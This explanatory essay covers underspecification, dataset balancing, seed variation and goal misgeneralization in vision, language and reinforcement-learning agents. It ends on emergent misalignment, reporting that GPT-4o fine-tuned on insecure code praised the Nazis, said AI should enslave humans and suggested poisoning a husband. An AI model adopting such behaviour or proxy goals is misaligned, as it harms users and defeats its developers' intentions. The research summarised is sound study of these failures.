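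CLIP differed from earlier networks in many ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) separately tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the amount of data, its variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text at test time, and the loss function. Only the more diverse training images made much difference. Networks trained on the same web images without captions were similarly robust, and adding captions to ImageNet photographs barely improved robustness.

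This is probably the strongest evidence that variety helps outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that more sources are always better. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues compared six web sources of captioned images in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022). Each source was best for some kinds of test, and models trained on a mixture tended to be less robust than models trained on the best single source.

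It also doesn't show that CLIP learned the intended rules. A web collection already contains sketches and paintings, so a test on sketches may no longer be out-of-distribution. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes removing everything except natural photographs from a large web dataset. CLIP models trained on the remaining photographs did much worse on artistic renditions. This suggests that much of the benefit came from having seen similar pictures in training, and less from a rule that carries over to unfamiliar ones. The distinction may not matter much for a practical system if the training data covers everything the system will encounter, but it matters a great deal for inputs that nobody can collect yet.

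Captioned images may also teach a different vision network to use shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks still relied mainly on texture, but networks guided by language during training relied markedly more on shape. The change came from the training signal rather than more varied pictures, so it doesn't contradict the results of Fang and colleagues, who measured robustness.

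### The limits of balancing

If negation words predict the label "contradiction", dataset designers can add examples until the correlation disappears. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued more generally that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label, and that any word that does is a sign of a flawed dataset.

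Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) replied in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing can't solve this problem. Balancing single words leaves pairs of words that a more powerful model can exploit, and balancing the pairs leaves longer combinations. Suppose an input has three yes-or-no features and all eight combinations are equally common. If no single feature or pair of features gives any information about the label, the only rules left are "yes if an odd number of features are present" and its opposite. Balancing this thoroughly removes every partial clue and leaves the kind of rule that transformers have trouble generalizing.

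Schwartz and Stanovsky also argued that balancing removes things a model ought to learn. People who are asleep are usually not playing football, and a model that understands language should expect this unless the text indicates otherwise. A dataset in which sleeping people play football half the time would teach it something false. In the toy example, shape predicts the label perfectly because it is the intended rule, and the only way to balance it would be to label half the cubes wrongly. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommended richer context, models that can decline to answer, and less reliance on large fine-tuning datasets.

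The argument is convincing against balancing everything, but few of the repairs above attempt that. Min and colleagues targeted one shortcut, and so did Sagawa and colleagues when they discarded most of the examples that agreed with gender. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows why designers need knowledge of the task, and not just correlations, to decide what to target. A word can predict the label even if changing the word wouldn't change the label, and a word that doesn't predict the label can still affect it. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for ordinary photographs depend most on shape, while those for satellite images depend more on texture. In satellite images, texture may be what distinguishes a forest from a field, so repainting them could remove the best evidence they contain.

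A correlation can also be partly legitimate, so that it is wrong either to leave it as it is or to remove it completely by balancing the data. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Lists do sometimes make an answer clearer, so the researchers aimed for a model that favours them about as often as people do on the same answers, rather than one that is indifferent to them.

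## Repeated training runs on the same data

Networks fine-tuned on the same inference data can get very different scores on tests of word order even when only their random seeds differ. A seed is a number that sets the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. To check whether a dataset determines which rule a network learns, researchers train many copies with different seeds, confirm that they score about equally in-distribution, and then compare them out-of-distribution. If their out-of-distribution scores differ widely, the copies have learned different rules, and neither the data nor the rest of the training procedure determined which rule each copy learned.

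Suppose 100 networks learn from the original toys, which were all large red cubes or small blue balls. If 60 then output yes for a small red ball and 40 output no, some are using colour and others are not, although all 100 fit the training data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training does not determine which of several equally well-scoring rules the network learns. With the pooled X-rays, by contrast, recognising the hospital lowered the average error. If a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does, every copy should learn it, so all the copies would fail in the same way.

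Copies' scores can also differ by luck when the test set is small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between the copies.

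### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

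The researchers then tested the networks on pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. Random guessing would score 50%, and a network that always answers "follows" when the words overlap would score 0%.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
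| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Nobody could have predicted these differences from the standard test. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies form two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that treats a sentence roughly as a bag of words. The groups occupy separate regions of low loss, so the weaker copies had not just made less progress toward the same solution.

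In contrast, all 100 copies failed on the passive sentences in the last row, though each scored at least 99% when the hypothesis did follow from a passive premise. They had evidently learned the same shortcut for passives, so the lack of variation did not indicate success.

### Medical, genetic and epidemic models

D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in several other fields. They fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs from the new camera could not easily explain the difference. Ten copies of a system for classifying skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain this for all but one of the types tested.

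For text, they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender stereotypes, they checked whether each model rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Across the 100 fine-tuned models, the correlation between these judgments and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Scores on the ordinary task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90 and poorly predicted which models relied on gender. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results.

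Another experiment used 15 networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. When the researchers changed the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests unrelated to the diagnosis, the networks' scores fell and varied more between networks. Some networks therefore relied more than others on when and how staff ordered tests. A network trained without the time stamps did equally well on the ordinary test set.

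The genomics experiment varied the choice of features instead of the seed. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that a model can use one in place of another. The researchers built 1,000 models of eye pressure, each with a different selection of variants. The models did about equally well on British patients but varied far more on patients from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between scores on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the model that did best on British patients would hardly help in finding a good one for the others.

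The epidemic example shows why more data of the same kind may not help. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people infect others, and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D*, and only this difference can be estimated from the case counts. Both β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 1.2 with *D* = 1 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for *D* determined which forecast their training procedure produced. More precise counts from the same weeks would not show which forecast is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

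### Maze agents and colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used repeated runs to study an earlier maze agent that had learned to reach a yellow line and then chose a yellow gem over a red line. They built a simpler maze, which cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and tested more than 1,000 agents over more than 10 million episodes. The seed determined both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the agents' training data came from the same source but wasn't identical.

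In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Most then chose a yellow gem over a red line, as the original agent had. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. The same training seemed to produce some agents that used colour and some that used shape.

The explanation has more to do with how computers store pictures. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. Against a black background, the objects are visible in these channels:

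| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | yes | yes |
| Yellow gem | yes | yes |
| Red line | yes | no |
| Green line | no | yes |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, agents trained on black backgrounds split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. A designer who considered only "colour" and "shape" as possible rules would have missed rules that use a single channel. Lines of several colours in training would have contradicted those rules.

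This explanation is incomplete. Agents that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to choose the gem over a red line, but this relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation. Other agents learned to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel, so they should have had no choice of channel. They still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

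They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and looked for outliers. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly favoured purple lines.

### How many runs reveal a rare outcome

If one training run in 500 produces a particular kind of outlier, the chance that *n* runs produce none is (1 − 1/500)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 5%:

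*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 ≈ 1,497

| Training runs | Chance of at least one outlier |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,497 | 95% |

On one graphics processor, 1,497 runs would take about six weeks in the simplified maze and nearly seven years in the original.

The rate of 1 in 500 is very uncertain because it comes from a single case among 512 agents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000, so the number of runs required could be anywhere from roughly 280 to 60,000. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched through 22 measurements of each agent, so at least one agent was likely to look unusual in some way.

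By the same calculation, if 100 copies all behave well, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be about 3%, and with ten copies it could be 26%. Even thousands of runs help only if the tests include a situation in which the outlier behaves differently. Developers who release a single model can test it directly, but as D'Amour and colleagues point out, the results apply to that model, not to the procedure that produced it. The developers would have to repeat the tests after retraining.

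### The spread before and after adding varied data

Distinguishing examples can nearly eliminate the variation between runs. Adding 101 of the swapped sentences from Min and colleagues to the training data raised BERT's 15-run average on swapped subjects and objects from 19% to 53%. With 405 examples, the average rounded to 100%, so no run can have scored below about 92%. But the models also became less likely to label a hypothesis as following from its premise. On most other pairs with high word overlap where the hypothesis did follow, accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. Scores on passives remained low, at 29% with 405 added examples and 13% with 1,215. Min and colleagues suspect that BERT had not learned enough about passives in pretraining for a few examples of another construction to help.

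Broader data has had less consistent effects. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. The larger network was more accurate on every test. Its accuracy varied less between copies on pixelated photographs (a standard deviation of 0.8 points instead of 2.4) but more on photographs with altered contrast (1.9 instead of 0.8). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the networks had different designs and all the copies of the larger one shared the same pretrained weights.

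In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned six copies of a speech recogniser on the same 460 hours of clear recordings, using a different random seed for each. The copies' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on new recordings of the same kind, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The copy with the lowest error rate on the similar recordings had the highest on the different collection.

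They also measured gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, and compared the effect of the seed with that of the level of audio compression. The seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of recordings, but in only six after they added 500 hours of more difficult recordings. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings had increased the variation between seeds by 37%. In another experiment, they kept the number of recordings fixed, and the results suggested that variety was responsible, but six seeds were too few to confirm it.

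A low spread can also mean that every run has failed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave the last layers of a small language model new random weights and retrained it on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. They trained 80 copies on each mixture, each with a different random seed. With 5% questions, most copies scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% while another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored about 25% or higher. Averaging the scores would have made the improvement look steady and hidden the split at 10% between copies that had learned the format and copies that hadn't.

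*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, a larger language model, on problems that combine simpler ones. The standard deviation between seeds reached 9.4 points with 50 or 100 examples of such problems. It was low with 25 or fewer, when every run failed, and with 150 or more, when every run succeeded. Near the threshold between failure and success, a single run is weak evidence of whether the training data is varied enough.

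### Agreement on an unintended rule

Copies that agree and score well on ordinary tests may still all have learned the same shortcut, as the BERT copies did for passives. If a network's bias towards colour is strong enough, all 100 copies in the toy example will answer yes to a small red ball, even though the training data fits the shape rule equally well. Changing the seed does not remove that bias. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying other choices, such as the optimiser and the learning rate, would reveal many more rules that fit the same data.

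This matters for large language models, because developers can rarely afford to pretrain them repeatedly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million weights and found that training was highly consistent apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models' next-word probabilities. Late in training, copies of the larger models became more alike again, while copies of the smaller ones never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words. Neither result shows that the rules the copies share are the intended ones.

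Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, and repeated runs can produce the same unwanted behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmful behaviour increased substantially in all five copies of each model fine-tuned on each dataset. The seed affected only the size of the increase, and one small model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), researchers varied the learning schedule on a narrow dataset that causes broad misbehaviour, and found no run that fit the data equally well and behaved better. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that this kind of misbehaviour appeared consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

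## Game-playing agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward when it succeeds. Training adjusts the agent's weights so that it repeats rewarded actions more often. Here the intended rule is a goal, such as collecting a coin, but the agent may instead learn a proxy goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. In a new situation, it can keep all its skills but use them to pursue the proxy goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

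Games are good for experiments on training diversity because designers can use a program to generate as many levels as they want and choose exactly what varies between them.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game CoinRun to demonstrate the problem. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

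The levels varied a lot, but moving right worked in all of them, so the variety didn't teach the agent which goal to pursue. It even helped make this failure possible by teaching the agent to cross unfamiliar levels. Agents that train on too few levels tend to memorise sequences of moves, so they get stuck in new ones.

The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some share of the training levels. With randomly placed coins in only 2% of levels, agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more. An agent that runs to the end sometimes touches the coin by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than this estimate, so they weren't completely indifferent to it.

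The agents may have learned "go to the end wall" rather than "move right", since both rules fit the training levels. To distinguish between these rules, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Their agents have two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and in ordinary levels a visible coin made no discernible difference to its prediction. But the actor ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 tests, so the two parts had learned different shortcuts from the same levels.

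### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged that region from size 1 (the corner alone) to size 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because an agent that simply goes to the corner misses the cheese in many of these training mazes.

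In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so the agent couldn't rely on location as a shortcut. At test time, the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, following colour instead of shape. The later study of more than a thousand agents traced part of this preference to how images store yellow.

The preference for colour doesn't hold in all mazes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, then offered them pairs of other objects. These agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Each training sequence used only one random seed, but the overall tendency is based on 108 agents trained on different sequences. Designers therefore can't predict from one agent's behaviour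 in one maze which feature another agent will follow in a different maze, even when both are convolutional networks.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, and only chests earn a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent was usually short of keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. Unlike "move right" in CoinRun, collecting keys did not earn a reward in itself. But the agent collected keys more often than it opened chests, and collecting a key usually led to opening a chest, which may have made collecting keys easier to learn.

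### A partner who is always right

The feature that varies too little can also be another player's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, with a partner it can follow. During training the partner was an expert, so following it earned the same reward as finding the right order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed this partner too and collected negative rewards.

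*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it kept repeating a wrong path even after its partner had left. A program generated new training worlds, but the agent's partners in them were all near-perfect experts. More worlds of the same kind would not have contradicted the rule "follow the partner", but a partner who sometimes made mistakes would have. *Goal Misgeneralization* proposes training with a wider range of partners.

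### When a proxy goal costs too little

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to make a large difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when useful levels are rarer. It defines a distinguishing level for a given proxy goal, the equivalent of a distinguishing example.

Let *V*(π, θ) be the average total reward that agent π earns in level θ for the intended goal, and let *V**(θ) be the highest average any agent could earn there. In both totals, rewards count for less the later they come.

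- A level is non-distinguishing if every agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly also earns *V**(θ).
- A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly earns less than *V**(θ) − *C*.

If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, an agent can go to the corner, stay there and earn nothing, so the level is distinguishing. The definition requires only one such agent, because another might come across the cheese on its way to the corner.

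Suppose that a share α of the training levels and a much larger share β of the levels in later use are *C*-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The total reward in each level ranges from 0 to 1. In practice, training rarely finds the best possible agent, so let the optimisation error ε be the most by which an agent's average reward can fall short of the best possible when training stops. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, training can stop at an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

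In the proof, that agent loses no reward in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the allowed error. In later use, it loses more than *C* in a share β of the levels, so its average reward falls more than β*C* short of the best. For example, if 1% of training levels have cheese outside the corner, ignoring the cheese lowers average reward by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average can end with an agent that ignores the cheese.

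The same calculation shows that a share larger than ε isn't always enough to rule out the proxy goal. If the agent loses only 0.2 in each distinguishing level, because it often reaches the cheese by accident or a little late, its average loss is 0.2α. That loss stays within an error of 0.02 until distinguishing levels make up 10% of training. The theorem shows only that the average reward can't rule out an agent with the proxy goal. It doesn't predict that training will produce one, because it leaves out simplicity bias.

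So, unlike the ideal learner in the earlier proofs, ordinary reinforcement learning can keep a shortcut despite a few counterexamples.

### Minimising the largest regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing what training tries to achieve. An agent's regret in a level is its shortfall from the best possible reward:

regret = *V**(θ) − *V*(π, θ)

Training should minimise the agent's largest regret in any level, rather than maximise its average reward over a fixed mix of levels. In practice, a second program, called the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those.

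Suppose there are 100 training levels, the best possible reward in each is 1, and the cheese is outside the corner in only one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Agent | Reward in the 99 ordinary levels | Reward in the distinguishing level | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, a little slowly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

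The agent that ignores the cheese does better on average, but the agent with the intended goal has a lower maximum regret. The rarity of the level that distinguishes the two agents doesn't affect the comparison of maximum regret.

If agents can see the whole level, a single agent could in principle act optimally in every level, so the largest regret can be as low as zero. An agent whose largest regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret is at most ε in any mix of those levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that an agent within ε of the best in every possible mix must have a largest regret of at most ε.

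The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything, because two levels may then look identical but require different actions. It also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels.

Regret works better here than the more obvious choice of training on the levels where the agent earns the least reward. An adversary that selects for low reward will pick levels no agent can solve, such as mazes with the cheese walled in. When the researchers tried this in the corner maze, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable for most of the training mixes. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has zero regret because no agent could do better, so an adversary that measures regret correctly would not favor it.

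### Tests with rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games based on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested agents only on levels from the distinguishing generator. The last column gives the share at which agents trained on randomly sampled levels reliably pursued the intended goal.

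| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that random sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents still learned to play the game. They did well in ordinary levels, and in levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, they went capably to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys.

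The researchers compared random sampling with two existing methods that use an adversary. Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall. Neither method is given advance information about which levels are distinguishing.

With either method, agents usually learned the intended goal even when distinguishing levels were rarer. In the corner maze, every adversarial version worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The adversary had found the few levels with cheese outside the corner and used them much more often than random sampling would. But when the researchers kept the walls fixed and tried the cheese in 122 positions, some agents that reached it in most positions still failed in a few.

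Both methods have to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible reward. The researchers could calculate that reward exactly in these small mazes. With the exact figure, ACCEL was highly robust in all three games at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000. Nobody can calculate the best possible reward in most real tasks, so the researchers also tried substituting the highest reward the agent had earned in each level.

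With this substitute, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in keys and chests. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so an agent collecting keys rarely earns a high reward by chance. The best reward on record therefore stays low, which makes the agent's estimated regret small, and the adversary selects too few of the levels that would correct the agent. ACCEL also edits the levels it has stored, which apparently made the error worse by filling the collection with variations on the wrong levels. Prioritized level replay, which can't edit levels, was less affected.

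Training for longer helped a little. In the dish game with 0.1% distinguishing levels, random sampling gradually stopped producing the proxy goal after 200 million steps. But with smaller shares of those levels, even 1,500 million steps of random sampling did not match what most adversarial versions achieved in 200 million.

The required share of distinguishing levels also depends on how noticeable the proxy is. To encourage agents to follow the dish, the researchers had put its position into the agent's input six times and the cheese's once. When they included the dish only once, all the methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra copies made random sampling much more likely to fail but had little effect on the adversarial methods. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks over-rely on features with a strong signal. The figures of 1% and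 10%, measured in three particular games, are therefore not a general rule for how many distinguishing levels to add.

### What the adversary needs

An adversary can only select from levels that a person or program can produce. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels and ACCEL's edits couldn't create any, agents learned the proxy goal. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL succeeded even without distinguishing levels in the original mix. So designers don't have to identify the proxy goal or mark the levels that expose it, but their generator has to be able to vary the feature that separates the proxy goal from the intended one. In CoinRun, the adversary would find no useful levels if the generator couldn't move the coin.

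Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure when the goal is to reach the cheese. In more complicated tasks, designers may write a reward formula that works in ordinary situations but is wrong in unusual ones. An agent that behaves as intended would then appear to have high regret in those unusual situations, and the adversary would train it on them until it behaved differently. These reward errors are like the careless labeller's mistake of marking a blue cube "no", except that the adversary would seek out the levels that contain them.

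### Turner's objection

Using training data to contradict simpler rules assumes that an agent will abandon a proxy goal once that goal stops earning the full reward. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes this, based on evidence from one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During that agent's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region of the maze.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would match that figure. A simple formula based on three distances, such as the distance from the corner to the cheese, predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the choice point to the cheese mattered even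 after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to have drawn the agent towards it.

They also found that 11 of the 128 channels at one stage of the network tracked where the cheese was. By changing a single number in one of these channels, they could often send the agent to a place they chose. The agent still ignored some targets, much as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

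An agent trained with cheese throughout the 5-by-5 region sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and occasionally to neither. Turner concludes that it had learned several goals that become active in different situations, and that some of them would not have maximised the training reward on their own. Turner uses this result to argue against the idea that training selects the rules that earn the most reward, with simplicity bias only breaking ties between them. If that were right, the agent should always go to the cheese, because going to the corner often earns nothing.

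The maze results support the conclusion about several goals better than they support the attack on reward. The training cheese was always in the top-right region, so no training maze clearly contradicts the rule "head for the top right, then go to the cheese once it is close". An agent with this rule would earn nearly all the available reward, losing at most a little time on detours. The agent's behaviour in new mazes looks much like this rule, so the result is compatible with a process that favours high reward, as long as the candidate rules include combinations of goals. A combined rule would also explain why larger cheese regions helped only gradually. Each larger region rules out "go to the corner", but training may not rule out a combined rule until the region covers much of the maze.

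Designers who list only single goals as alternatives to the intended one will miss these combinations of goals. The agent in CoinRun also lacks one clearly defined goal, because its actor moves right while its critic assigns high value to the wall.

Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the idea that reward comes first. In their corner maze, 1% of the levels could have cheese anywhere, so an agent that always went to the cheese would have earned more reward than one that favoured the corner. Random sampling still produced agents that went to the corner. The researchers also tried confining the cheese to a region around the corner in the levels that distinguish the two goals, as in the mazes Turner discusses. Random sampling did badly with every size of region, up to the whole maze, while the adversarial methods sometimes succeeded.

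But raising the share of rare levels to 10%, or letting an adversary concentrate on them, did change which goal those agents learned. Turner is therefore right that reward isn't a strict filter, but agents are less likely to keep a proxy goal when it loses them more reward. Other factors matter too, since 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun and 1% was too few in the corner maze.

### Goals left over from earlier training

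Agents can also keep a preference after it stops earning reward. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents to reach one object, then trained them to reach a different one. Features of the first object still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them.

They explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training changes the values only as much as it needs to make the current target attractive enough. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

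*w*_new = *w* + ((*t* − *φ*·*w*) / |*φ*|²) × *φ*

Here *w* lists the values of the features, *φ* has a 1 for each feature of the target and a 0 for the rest, *t* is the value the target has to reach, and |*φ*|² is the number of features the target has, which is 2. Suppose *t* is 4 and all values start at 0. The agent trains on red crosses, then on red rings:

| After training on | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of a red cross | Value of a red ring |
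|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Then red rings | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The ring gains only 1, because red already supplies part of the target value, and the cross loses nothing. In this example the agent ends up preferring red crosses, although its latest training rewarded only red rings. The experiments showed the same general effects. Shared features became stronger, and new ones gained less value than they would have alone. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others.

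The second stage in these runs contained only the new target, so an agent that still pursued crosses never met one and lost no reward for its old preference. The runs therefore don't show agents resisting reward. Changing the target is not enough to contradict an earlier goal. The new levels also have to include the old target and reduce the agent's reward for choosing it.

Training order mattered in some of these experiments, particularly when the two targets shared a feature. Overall, it explained relatively little, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

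## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

A pretrained language model can already imitate a careful doctor, a swindler or a film villain, because its training text contains all of them. A few thousand fine-tuning examples are too few to teach most behaviours from scratch, so they mainly change which existing behaviours the model uses and when. Designers can influence this through the fine-tuning examples or through the text used to train the model before fine-tuning.

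### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that, when asked about other things, the model praised the Nazis, said AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a woman who had had enough of her husband feed him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

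At least two rules fit the 6,000 examples, a narrow one ("write insecure code, and otherwise behave as before") and a broad one ("behave badly"). Every example is a coding request with a bad answer, so none contradicts the broad rule. Evans (2025) gives a similar explanation in *Emergent Misalignment*, that training encourages malice in one domain with no offsetting pressure to stay aligned elsewhere.

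Betley and colleagues also tried a dataset with the same insecure answers, but in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). A helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher, so these examples fit good behaviour as well as bad. In those tests, training on insecure code caused broad misalignment only when the context made the code look malicious.

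The effect also occurs with training data other than code. According to Quanta Magazine, models fine-tuned on small datasets of bad medical or risky financial advice gave malicious answers 40% of the time.

### Why the broad rule wins

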